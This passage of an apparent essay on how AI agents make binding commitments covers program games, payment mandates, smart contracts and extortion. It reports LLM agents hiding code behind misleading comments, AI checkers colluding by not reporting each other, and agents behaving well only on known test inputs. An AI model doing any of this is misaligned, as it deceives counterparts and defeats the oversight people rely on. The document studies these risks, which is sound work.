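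Here simulation benefits the threatener at the target's expense. Kovařík and colleagues also found games in which simulation leaves both players worse off. Before giving one agent access to a second agent's code, a designer should therefore ask what the second agent could gain from having its code read. Access is likely to help both agents if the second could gain only trust, but may be harmful if it could also make demands.

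### Private information

The results so far assume that both players know each other's payoffs. In practice, an agent may not know whether the other side needs the server urgently or could easily wait. A principal with a routine job then has a reason to submit a program that bargains as if the job were urgent, and two such programs may collide even though one side could easily have waited.

DiGiovanni and Clifton addressed this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their programs can set conditions for disclosing private information as well as for acting. For example, A's program might reveal A's deadline only if B's program reveals B's deadline and will not use A's deadline against A. They proved a folk theorem that gives conditions under which the players can reach outcomes that remain efficient once all the private information is known.

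This requires information that the other side can check. An agent can read another program's code to see how it scores outcomes, but it cannot tell from the code whether a customer is waiting for the results. The problem of choosing among equilibria also remains, because two agents that know each other's deadlines may still disagree about how much weight to give them.

### Experiments with language models and code

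Agents built on language models can commit this way only if the models understand each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced nearly all the names with random strings. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness. Newer models may do better, but an agent that relied on predictions this accurate would misjudge some of its partners.

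Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each pairing ran ten times, with ten stages per run. At each stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's current code during play. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and some to use deception where it helped.

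The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, but their behaviour shows the danger of trusting code that looks harmless. In a coin-collecting game, one agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function, with comments describing a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the prediction under an uninformative name.

The programs also read their opponents' code less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied on past moves, and many resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each program played ten rounds per stage, so cooperation could have come from ordinary reciprocity instead of conditional commitment. The same problem affects another test, where pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. The programs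 cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds, but they could also see past moves. A one-round game would separate the two explanations.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) used o4-mini to write one agent's program in reply to the other's, then swapped roles and repeated. In three small coordination games, the programs reached the best joint result almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together, results varied widely and got worse in the later steps. The agents had the same interests in all of these games, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a conflict. The model read the other agent's program when it wrote each new one, but the finished programs didn't read each other, so each new program was a follower's reply to fixed code.

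### How much agents need to know about each other

Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave eight simple programs only partial information about their opponents in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated only if its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with under full information.

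Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 80% and received information about their opponents' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. The threshold was 14% transparency for programs that required a probability of only 50%, and full transparency for those that required certainty. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen, and the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out the server game's conflict over who gets more.

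Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger because they are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another. If such systems cooperate by not reporting each other's failures, the people relying on the checks are worse off. More transparency between agents is therefore not always better for people outside the game.

They also proved a limit that applies to testing. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants. Then, if nobody randomizes, the programs can achieve only the Nash equilibria of the original game. For example, if B tests A's agent on a known set of inputs, A can submit an agent that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. The tests deter this only if A's agent can't distinguish them from the real encounter.

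### Learning to make voluntary commitments

Agents can also make conditional commitments without showing each other any code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent first proposes its next action. All the agents then see the combined plan and decide whether to commit to it. If everyone accepts, the environment enforces the plan. If anyone refuses, each agent chooses freely.

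The researchers trained agents by trial and error to propose, accept and act, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect when there was no agreement. Agents trained independently without commitments learned to defect, and so did agents that could offer each other payments.

Committing to several rounds at once can make agreement possible when no single round offers a deal that benefits both agents. In another game, one agent could earn 2 in a round while the other lost 1, or both could earn 0. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earned each an average of 0.5 per round.

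Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in this system. To steer agents away from such results, Zhu and colleagues added an optional training rule that penalises proposals leaving any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement. One developer can impose this rule on all its agents, but rival companies would have to agree to use it.

The right to refuse would also change the bargaining in the server game. If B expects 2 from random play without an agreement, it will reject a plan that gives A 4 and B 1, but accept one that gives each 3. But if A can show that it will Insist whenever negotiations fail, B expects only 1 without an agreement and has no reason to refuse the first plan. The procedure's designer therefore has to control what happens after a refusal as well as after an agreement.

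### What prevents commercial use

The programs in the theory are short and have fixed rules, while commercial agents often run on neural networks with billions of parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* explains why such networks can't practically read each other. Each network would need to be large enough to process the other's parameters, and very different parameters can produce similar behaviour. A company could put a short bargaining program in charge of its agent's decisions, but the program's code would reliably show what the agent will do only if the program controlled the agent completely.

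Proofs are also impractical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out their results mathematically because running their programs' proof searches would take far too much computation. Some of the results still depend on an unsolved problem about how long it takes to prove that a search will fail. Simulation is more practical for small programs, but simulating a commercial agent would require access to its model, its instructions and the data it will use.

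Companies also have good reasons to keep their code private. A bargaining program may reveal the highest price its owner would pay, and a rival that reads it first can write a program to exploit it. To prevent this, both sides would have to submit their final programs before either sees the other's. They would also need proof that the disclosed program is the one running, which the next section covers.

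The most workable version today would probably have the server's host publish a few short programs, run them itself and let each principal choose one without seeing the other's choice. Nobody would need to read unfamiliar code, and Tennenholtz's comparison would be reliable because two principals that chose the same program would have identical code. The host would still have to decide which programs to offer. If it offered only the matching program and one that always Yields, each principal would do better by choosing the matching program whatever the other did, and both would earn 3. The arrangement works only if the principals can't commit to Insist somewhere else.

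## Making a commitment binding in a deployed system

The strength of an agent's commitment depends on how hard it is for its principal, its operator or the model's supplier to undo it. A prompt or a published policy adds little strength, because whoever wrote it can rewrite it. For example, A's operator could show B a prompt instructing A to always Insist on the server, and then, without B seeing it, delete that line, switch models or let a second program give up the server on A's behalf.

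A prompt can also fail without anyone changing it, because a language model may misread an instruction or another agent may persuade it not to follow one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents, therefore does not rely on the model for important checks. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code to verify what the agent submits.

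### Six ways to bind an agent

The main commitment devices bind different things, and most of them leave someone able to undo the commitment:

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | Who can verify it | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow or smart contract | Money or moves under its control | The escrow holder, or anyone with a key to change the contract | Anyone who can read its terms and balance | Locked-up money and fees | A wrong payout, often irreversible |
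| Attestation by secure hardware | Which program a machine runs | The operator, by starting another program | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker and has the program's fingerprint | Special hardware and published code | A different fingerprint, or no sign at all if the chip's key leaks |
| Signed mandate | What a payment provider will approve | The principal, by signing another | The parties that receive it | A signature and a check for each purchase | A signed rejection |
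| Fixed model version | The model's weights | The supplier or the operator | Usually only the supplier | Missed improvements and fixes | Unexplained changes in behaviour |
| Legal contract | The principal | The parties, by agreement | The parties, and later a court | Drafting and lawsuits | A breach, with compensation months later |
| Reputation | The future business of a named agent or company | The principal, by changing names | Anyone with access to the record | Short-term gains given up | A broken promise on the record |

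A's principal could put 2 points in escrow and forfeit them if A Yields, which is enough to make A Insist. But the escrow holder has to learn whether A Yielded, probably from the server's host, so the commitment is only as reliable as the host's report.

In a program game, each side needs proof that the program it has read is the one running, and attestation supplies it. A secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. B compares this with the fingerprint of the program that A published. The fingerprint doesn't cover anything the program reads later, so if A's program fetches its instructions from a web page, the operator can edit the page without changing the fingerprint. The attested program therefore has to contain the commitment itself and control A's only route to the server. B should also ask for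 a newly signed fingerprint at each encounter, because the operator may have switched programs since the previous encounter.

A fixed model version is a weaker commitment, because the other side usually cannot tell which version produced an answer, and the prompt and tools can still change. Cryptography can prove which network ran, but this is slow. According to *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), it takes 10 to 20 times the normal running time for networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Attestation avoids most of that slowdown but requires trust in the chip's maker.

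A legal contract can cover actions that software cannot detect, such as a payment through another bank account. But no court will rule before the server hour is over. Common-law courts may also refuse to enforce a sum meant only to punish, and a commitment device often needs such a penalty.

Reputation can make an agent's commitment binding without these mechanisms. Suppose A is known for always Insisting, which earns it 4 per meeting instead of the 2 it would average in random play. If B Insists anyway, A can Yield and get 1, or Insist, get 0 and keep its reputation. Insisting gives up 1 now and preserves 2 in each later meeting, so it is worthwhile if A expects more than half a later meeting on average. This assumes that later opponents see A's record and believe it. A principal can also abandon a bad name, so the most it can lose is the difference in value between a good name and a new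 one. Sun and colleagues point out that software agents are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one operator runs many false identities.

### A buyer's agent with a limit of 100

Suppose a machine part is worth 150 to a company and costs the seller 60 to supply. The seller's agent knows both figures and names a final price. The company gives its own agent a spending limit of 100. If the seller's agent believes the limit is fixed, its best price is 100, so the company gains 50 and the seller gains 40. If it thinks the company would raise the limit, it asks for 140, because the company would rather gain 10 than lose the deal. The seller then gains 80.

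Under AP2, the purchase would go like this:

1. The buyer's agent drafts a payment mandate, a signed permission to pay, with a maximum of 100. The company approves it on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate names the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
2. The two agents put together an order, and the seller signs the items and the price. Suppose the price is 140.
3. The buyer's agent sends the mandate and a request to pay 140 to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details. The provider's code finds that 140 is over the limit and returns a signed rejection.
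4. If the seller signs a new order at 100, the provider approves it and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token to the seller with a separate checkout mandate, which covers the order, and the payment goes through.

The agent therefore can't exceed the limit even if the seller's agent has persuaded it to pay 140. Someone still has to enter the limit correctly. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in whole cents, but the example below the definition shows 100.50. A developer who followed the example and entered 100 for a hundred dollars would set a limit of one dollar.

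The seller, however, cannot check the limit. AP2 sends the checkout mandate to the seller, but the payment mandate, which contains the budget, goes to the credential provider, the payment networks and the payment processor. The seller's agent has only the buyer's word that the limit is 100, and an agent with a limit of 150 would say the same. The buyer's agent could show the seller the signed rejection, but this proves only that one mandate did not cover 140.

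The company can also raise the limit by signing another mandate for 140. AP2 has no rule against this, and the agent may present the new mandate once the provider has rejected the old one. The seller can also start the process. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. This is useful when an order is ambiguous, but it also lets the seller directly reach the one party that can release the agent from its limit, whereas Schelling's house seller had to look for that party.

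If the seller expects a higher limit unless it has proof to the contrary, there are four cases:

| Can the seller verify the limit? | Can the company raise it in time? | Seller asks | Company gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 140 | 10 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 140 | 10 | 80 |
| No | No | 140, and the sale fails | 0 | 0 |

The limit works as a commitment only in the first row. A fixed limit that the seller cannot verify is worst for both sides, because the seller holds out for a concession the buyer cannot make.

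Short expiry times make the limit safer for the company but less useful as a commitment. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the task needs, and the sample mandate lasts one hour. The company then has to set a limit again, so a seller that can wait an hour has reason to wait. If the offer ends within the hour and nobody at the company is available to sign a new mandate, the limit may hold for that sale.

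To make the limit last, the company could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it pays this seller more than 100 for the part. Buying at just over 100 would gain the company almost 50, so a deposit of 50 is enough to rule out every higher price. The seller's signed order would be evidence of the price. But if neither side gives way, both would gain from writing 100 on the order and having the company pay another 40 as a "delivery charge". A smart contract would not detect a payment made outside it, so the company also needs a legal contract that counts related payments towards the price.

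Showing the seller a limit can also raise the price the company pays. Suppose the seller doesn't know what the part is worth to the company and would have charged 80. Once it sees a limit of 100, it knows it can charge 100. A company that wants to use its limit as a commitment should therefore set it at the price it hopes to pay and keep any higher limit private.

In the rows where the sale goes through, the two sides gain a total of 90, so the commitment only changes how they divide it. If the seller has already bound itself to charge 140, a binding limit of 100 on the buyer's side prevents the sale, and neither side gains anything.

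### What agents can prove to each other in late 2026

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated AP2 to it, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the alliance's payment specifications as still in development, with AP2 and a Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent as starting points. AP2 is therefore a published protocol but not yet a finished FIDO standard.

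With AP2, a buyer's agent can prove to a seller that the user approved certain conditions, that the agent holds the key named in the approval, and that the order meets those conditions. The seller can prove that it offered particular items at a particular price. When both sides support the *AP2 Mandates* extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the seller must sign its terms in every checkout response and refuse to complete a purchase without a checkout mandate. Whoever checks a mandate returns a signed receipt, so the agent can later prove what the other party accepted or rejected.

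These proofs depend on who signs for the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, the seller trusts an outside issuer that gives the user a credential. In the other, the seller trusts the agent's provider, which holds the signing key. The provider must get the user's consent before signing and prevent the agent from accessing the key. But a provider that broke these rules could sign a higher limit itself, so the seller can't assume that only the user can raise the limit.

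More general proposals are at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that have not become standards:

- The IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft from September, would let an agent present a signed statement of what it may do, within what constraints and for how long.
- The IETF's *AAP* (2026), from July, would let an agent prove its identity, show a short-lived permission, pass permissions to another agent and give evidence of its current behaviour.
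- Kumar (2026), in *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)*, proposes permissions that a user can revoke, with an online check of whether a permission is still valid.
- The IETF's *A2A-Auth* (2026), from February, applies existing standards to agents that need to prove their identity and authority to each other, and aims to identify what those standards lack.

AP2 itself leaves the passing of permissions between agents outside its current version.

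Most of these proofs show what an agent may do, but to make a spending limit credible, the agent has to prove that it can't spend more. A signed limit doesn't prove this, because the company could also have signed a higher one. Revocation doesn't help either, because it only withdraws a permission, and the seller expects the company to grant a new, larger one. A credential provider could partly solve this by signing a statement that it won't accept a higher limit from the company before a given date. Developers could build this into an AP2 mandate, since AP2 lets them define new constraints, but the company might still pay through another provider.

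### How the first contract can take the gains

A smart contract is a program that runs as written once deployed on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. Others can read it, and its creator can't change it unless the code allows this. It can therefore provide the visibility and permanence that the mandate lacks, for anything it controls.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model such a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's future moves from the game. A single contract makes its owner a Stackelberg leader. In their model, being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy a contract that rules nothing out. If the other player can also deploy a contract, the first contract can depend on what the second contains.

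That dependence lets the first party punish the second for committing at all. Suppose that before the company sets its limit, the seller of the machine part deploys a contract that sells the part for 140, but not to any buyer that has bound itself to pay less. The company gains 10 if it stays unbound and nothing if it commits to a limit of 100, so it stays unbound. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the secret letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation would normally deter an attack, but it brings one on if the enemy can read it and has already bound itself to strike if the letter orders retaliation.

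Such a contract can require the other party to deploy one exact contract and check whether it was deployed, much as Tennenholtz's programs compare texts. This check doesn't require working out what the other side's code does.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast algorithm for finding what the first player can force when two players move in turn and see each other's moves. It works back from the end of the game. Wherever the second player chooses between two branches, the first can force an outcome on one branch if it can threaten an outcome on the other that is worse for the second player. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player can hand over a coin, and the other can then destroy both players. The coin's owner keeps it because the threat is empty, but hands it over if a contract will trigger the destruction automatically when the coin doesn't arrive.

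Landis and Schwartzbach call the use of such contracts to change a game's outcome a Stackelberg attack. The attack can hurt someone who makes no commitments. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) studies an auction of identical items in which the highest bidders win and each winner pays its own bid. Suppose three bidders compete for two items and know each other's values. Each item is worth 60 to the first bidder, 80 to the second and 100 to the third. Normally the second and third bidders each bid just over 60 and win.

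Now suppose the bidder with a value of 100 deploys the first contract. It will bid two of the smallest units of currency if the other two commit to bidding one unit each. Otherwise it will make its normal bid of just over 60. If the others agree, the leader is certain to get an item for almost nothing, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second one:

| | Bidder worth 60 | Bidder worth 80 | Bidder worth 100 | Auctioneer |
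|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| With the attack | 30 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

Both followers do better by agreeing, so the contract needs no penalty beyond a return to the normal auction. The auctioneer loses everything, and the total falls from 180 to 170 because the second item may go to the bidder who values it at 60. With these values, either of the other bidders could also have led the attack. The order of contracts therefore determines who gets the guaranteed item, but the auctioneer loses whichever bidder leads.

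The attack requires the bidders to have fairly similar valuations. A bidder that values the item far more than the other bidders do would refuse to join the lottery, although the leader can sometimes persuade it to join by promising it a free item. With many bidders whose values come from a uniform distribution, the conditions for the attack almost certainly hold if the number of bidders exceeds the number of items by less than 53%. The attack also works in theory on second-price auctions and on the mechanism that sets transaction fees on the Ethereum blockchain. These mathematical results don't show how often anyone has carried out such an attack.

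According to *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), when two or more vendors face a buyer who prefers to buy sooner, the first vendor to commit can sell at full price and take all of the buyer's gain. The vendor does this with a contract that depends on what the other parties commit to.

### Who controls the device

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperation between AI agents too often assumes that whoever operates a commitment device is honest. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who receives bids of 100 and 60 can add a false bid of 99, so that the winner pays 99 instead of 60. A decentralised commitment device is meant to prevent this by relying on cryptography and many computers instead of one trusted firm.

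Decentralisation doesn't remove the problem completely. On a blockchain, a block producer chooses which pending transactions to include and in what order. It can simulate other people's transactions and insert its own just before or after them to make a profit. This profit is called maximal extractable value. When the leader is whoever's contract comes first, the block producer can decide who leads by choosing the order. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete directly for the leader's role, for example by flooding the network so that rivals' commitments don't arrive. They cite an earlier experiment in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

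One example is a traffic signal that tells each of two cars to go fast, proceed with caution or stop. If both obey an honest signal, each earns about 4.3 on average. A car that proceeds with caution while the other stops earns 6, but would earn 7 by going fast. A penalty of more than 1 for disobeying removes this temptation, but it doesn't prevent bribery. An owner earns 7 when their car goes fast and the other stops, so they could pay the signal's operator 2 each time to show that signal and still keep 5, which is more than the honest average. Because the signals are supposed to be random, the other owner would struggle to prove that anything was wrong. An owner could also alter their car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast". Attestation has the same weakness when a program takes in false information.

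Most real systems monitor agents and punish cheating afterwards, because proving in advance that they won't cheat takes a lot of resources. This is reasonable when the possible gain from cheating is smaller than the penalty. It fails when a rare opportunity is worth so much more than usual that the gain exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention losses of $20 million from attacks that exploited such an imbalance.

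If an owner wants to keep an agent's code private, the agent can ask a mediator to vouch for it, but a dishonest agent can bribe the mediator to lie. If agents stop trusting the mediator, they have to predict each other from past behaviour and may lose some of the benefits of cooperation.

Several of the paper's authors work for blockchain organisations, and the paper is a call for research that includes no experiments. Its argument about operators still applies to the server. If the host tosses the coin that decides which agent leads, either agent's principal could bribe the host. Instead, each agent could submit a sealed random bit, 0 or 1. Once both bits are in, the agents open them, and A leads if they match and B leads if they differ. Neither the host nor one dishonest agent could then fix the result, as long as an agent that refuses to open its bit loses the toss.

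## Checking whether one agent can extort another

A device that holds an agent to a promise can also hold it to a threat, so a designer has to check whether one agent could use the device to extort another before giving it to them. Fixing who commits first prevents extortion in some cases and makes it possible in others.

### The ransom game

The ransom game is the earlier example in which simulation made a threat credible. A target Pays 3 or Refuses, and a threatener then attacks or doesn't. The threatener's payoff comes first:

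| | Threatener doesn't attack | Threatener attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Target Pays** | 3, −3 | 2, −13 |
| **Target Refuses** | 0, 0 | −1, −10 |

As before, the target can safely Refuse if neither side can commit, and both get 0.

Now suppose the threatener can commit before the target chooses, but only unconditionally. If it commits to attack, the target loses 10 by Refusing and 13 by Paying, so the target Refuses and the threatener gets −1. Committing to attack with some probability doesn't help either. Whatever the probability, the target loses 3 by Paying and doesn't make an attack less likely, so it still Refuses. The threatener's best unconditional commitment is never to attack, which gets it 0.

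A threatener that can commit to "attack if refused, and only then" does much better. The target now loses 3 if it Pays and 10 if it refuses, so it Pays, and the threatener collects 3 without attacking. The threatener moved first in both cases, but only the conditional commitment gave the target a reason to pay.

If the target commits first to Refuse and the threatener sees this, the threatener makes no threat, because it would only have to attack and lose 1. The target then pays nothing. But the threatener may not learn of the target's commitment in time. If it then commits to attacking after a refusal, the target refuses and the threatener attacks, giving payoffs of −1 for the threatener and −10 for the target.

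| Who commits first | Commitment | Does the other side see it in time? | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Threatener | Never attack (its best unconditional commitment) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Threatener | Attack if refused | Yes | 3 | −3 |
| Threatener | Attack if refused | No, and the target Refuses | −1 | −10 |
| Target | Refuse | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Target | Refuse | No, and the threatener commits to attack if refused | −1 | −10 |

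In this game, having one agent lead and the other follow limits threats only if the target leads or the leader's commitments cannot depend on what the follower does. But if each agent could attack the other, making one the leader protects it and exposes the other. Banning conditional commitments also rules out most promises and the matching programs that let agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

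To check a real interaction, a designer needs to know who can commit first, whether commitments can depend on the other side's choices, and what each side sees before committing. The designer should look for an agent that commits first but acts last, because it can make its action depend on what the other agent does.

The same combination can matter even when nobody attacks anyone. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (Su and Subramanian, 2022) describes a company that asks a lab to run simulations and then a factory to do trial runs. The lab wants the company to use a certain patent, and the factory wants it to adopt an advanced manufacturing process. Both must submit their test plans in advance, and the factory's plan can depend on the lab's result. In this kind of game, the order of submission changes the payoffs if the lab and the factory sometimes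 gain by persuading the company together, and if the factory, by committing first, can make a credible threat that restricts the lab's plan.

### Which commitments give a leader the most power

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, compared several kinds of commitment in games where the players commit in a fixed order:

| Kind | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
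| Unconditional | Nothing | "I will attack" |
| Conditional | The actions of players that commit later | "I will attack if you refuse" |
| Inductive | The commitments of players that commit later | "I will attack if you commit to refusing" |
| Mixed | Any of these, with odds in place of fixed actions | "I will attack 40% of the time" |

The agents commit in a fixed order because conditional commitments made at the same time can contradict each other. Suppose A commits to choosing the same server as B, and B commits to choosing a different server from A. No pair of choices satisfies both commitments. Commitments are also assumed to be unbreakable and to cover every case.

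The paper uses "extortion" in a wider, technical sense, to mean a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best it can make, given those already made and how later players will respond. By this definition, an agent that commits first to Insisting on the server is part of an extortion, even though it threatens nobody, and so is a target that commits first to Refusing to pay a ransom. Below, "optimal commitments" refers to such sets, and "extortion" has its ordinary meaning.

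An optimal conditional commitment combines one promise with a number of threats. The promise is the leader's part of the outcome it wants, and the threats cover everything else the follower might do. With two players, Harrenstein and colleagues find it as follows:

1. Take the outcome the leader likes best.
2. For each other action the follower could choose, find the leader's reply that hurts the follower most.
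3. If none of these leaves the follower better off than complying, the leader can enforce the outcome. If one does, try the leader's next-best outcome.

In the ransom game, the threatener's best outcome is payment without an attack. The target's only other action is to refuse, and the threatener can make it lose 10 for refusing, so the threatener can enforce payment.

Another of the paper's games shows how much the kind of commitment matters. The leader's payoff comes first:

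| | Follower plays Top | Follower plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Left** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The leader can get 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to play Left 75% of the time. It gets 3 by committing to "Right if you play Top, Left if you play Bottom", because the follower then chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1. But conditional commitments aren't stronger than randomized ones in every game, nor are randomized ones always stronger. In a three-player example from the same paper, the leader can reach its best payoff by randomizing but not by making its action depend on what the others do.

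### When it pays to commit earlier

Committing first can be a disadvantage when players commit unconditionally to single actions, as in rock-paper-scissors. Harrenstein and colleagues proved that when two players can make conditional commitments, committing first never gives a player less than committing second.

Suppose A and B would reach some outcome if B committed first. If A commits first instead, it can promise to play its part in that outcome if B does the same, and threaten to answer any other action with whatever is worst for B. This fails only if B has an action that guarantees it a better result than that outcome, whatever A does. B can't have such an action, because B would have chosen it when committing first, and the outcome would not have occurred.

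The result reverses the earlier advice about the two sellers who each sell 12 − 2*p* + *q* units. There the follower earned more than the leader, 33.2 against 32.1, because the leader could commit only to a price. If the leader can instead commit to charging 5.80 when its rival charges 7.73, and to giving its product away otherwise, the rival earns 18.1 by complying and at most 18 by refusing. When the rival complies, the leader earns about 47.2. The rival would have earned 32 if both had set prices at the same time. A pricing rule that reacts to a competitor can therefore contain a threat, even if nobody ever sees the zero price because the competitor always complies.

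In the ransom game, committing first instead of second gets the threatener 3 rather than 0, and the target 0 rather than −3. Both therefore want to commit first, which is how a commitment race starts.

With three players, committing earlier can leave a player worse off. In one of the paper's examples, two allies with identical payoffs face an outsider. The allies prefer an outcome that gives each of them 2 and the outsider 1, while the outsider prefers one that gives it 2 and each ally 1. Only one of the allies can hurt the outsider. If the harmless ally commits first and the outsider second, the outsider gets its preferred outcome. If the ally that can hurt the outsider commits first and the harmless ally last, the allies get theirs.

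A third party can also protect a target if it commits early enough. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a game in which A hands the final decision to either B or C. Normally A lets B decide, and B picks the outcome that B and C both like best. If A can commit first, it threatens to let C decide unless B commits to A's favourite outcome. C would naturally choose the worst outcome for B, so B gives in, and C ends up with the outcome it likes least. C can prevent this by committing, before A does, to choosing an outcome that B prefers to giving in. If C can commit only after the others, it can't protect B, because everyone knows that C will then choose B's worst outcome.

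Inductive commitments give a leader more power in such groups. If a leader can respond only to actions, steering one follower may let a second follower threaten the first. If the leader can respond to commitments, it can punish the second follower for making that threat. With two players, inductive and conditional commitments are the same in this model, because the player that commits last simply chooses an action.

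### Efficient outcomes can still involve extortion

Every game has optimal conditional commitments that lead to an efficient outcome. Harrenstein and colleagues also proved that if optimal commitments lead to an outcome that everyone could improve on, the players can enforce the better outcome. The players keep the same threats but promise the better outcome, and the threats still work because complying is at least as attractive as before.

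Requiring an efficient outcome rules out some waste but does not protect the target from extortion. Paying the ransom transfers 3 from the target to the threatener, so the total payoff is the same as when the target refuses and is not attacked. Both outcomes are efficient, and only those with an attack are inefficient. A designer who measures total payoff therefore cannot distinguish successful extortion from no extortion.

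It is better to compare the target's outcome with what it would have had if the other agent could not commit to harming it. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since in each case an agreement leaves both sides better off than the worst case.

A target that pays a ransom ends up 3 worse off than if it had never met the threatener, whereas a buyer in an ordinary sale ends up better off for having met the seller.

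### How believable a threat has to be

Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the same problem in March 1959, the year before Schelling's book came out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which RAND published in 1968, he models a victim that can resist or comply and a threatener that can accept the result or punish the victim. Threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat more believable: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or appear irrational.

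In the ransom game, any forfeit over 1 is enough, because the threatening agent then loses more by backing down than by attacking. A threat can also work when the target isn't sure of an attack. If the target expects an attack after a refusal with probability *q*, it loses 10*q* on average by Refusing, so it does better to Pay whenever *q* is above 30%. An agent with a record of erratic behaviour might raise *q* above that level without any commitment device, so denying agents escrow and smart contracts doesn't rule out extortion.

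The target's estimate also depends on how the target values the possible losses, and the threatener can only guess at those values. Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail takes art as well as logic.

### Bargaining after both sides have fixed their threats

So far the ransom has been fixed at 3. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), John Nash let the parties negotiate. Each side first commits to a threat it will carry out if the talks fail. They then bargain, knowing each other's threats, and reach the Nash bargaining solution, which measures each side's gain relative to what it would get if the talks failed.

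If the two sides can pay each other freely, this means splitting the gains equally. Let *T* be the largest total they can reach by agreeing, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ what they would get if the talks failed. Player 1 then receives

*d*₁ + (*T* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Each player therefore chooses the threat that makes its own fallback payoff as high as possible relative to the other's. In the ransom game, *T* is 0. If the threatener commits to attack and the target commits to Refuse, their fallback payoffs are −1 and −10, and the threatener receives (0 − 1 + 10)/2 = 4.5. A threatener that could make one final demand would get more, since the target would pay anything up to 10.

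In Nash's model, a threat is worth making only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it, so Schelling's driver, who threatens to ram an old car with a new one, would gain nothing by making the threat. In Schelling's account, the threat works because the driver commits first and leaves nothing to negotiate.

The target also gains nothing here by committing first to Refuse. That commitment only determines what happens if the talks fail, and the target still pays 4.5 to avoid the attack. Committing early protects the target only if it also rules out a later settlement. Publishing a policy of refusing ransoms therefore doesn't protect a principal that lets its staff negotiate in an emergency.

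### Extortion in repeated games

When two agents meet many times, one can extort the other without announcing anything. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes the best-known method, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

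The extortioner chooses a factor *χ* (the Greek letter chi) and plays so that the long-run average scores satisfy

*s*(extortioner) − 1 = *χ* × [*s*(other) − 1],

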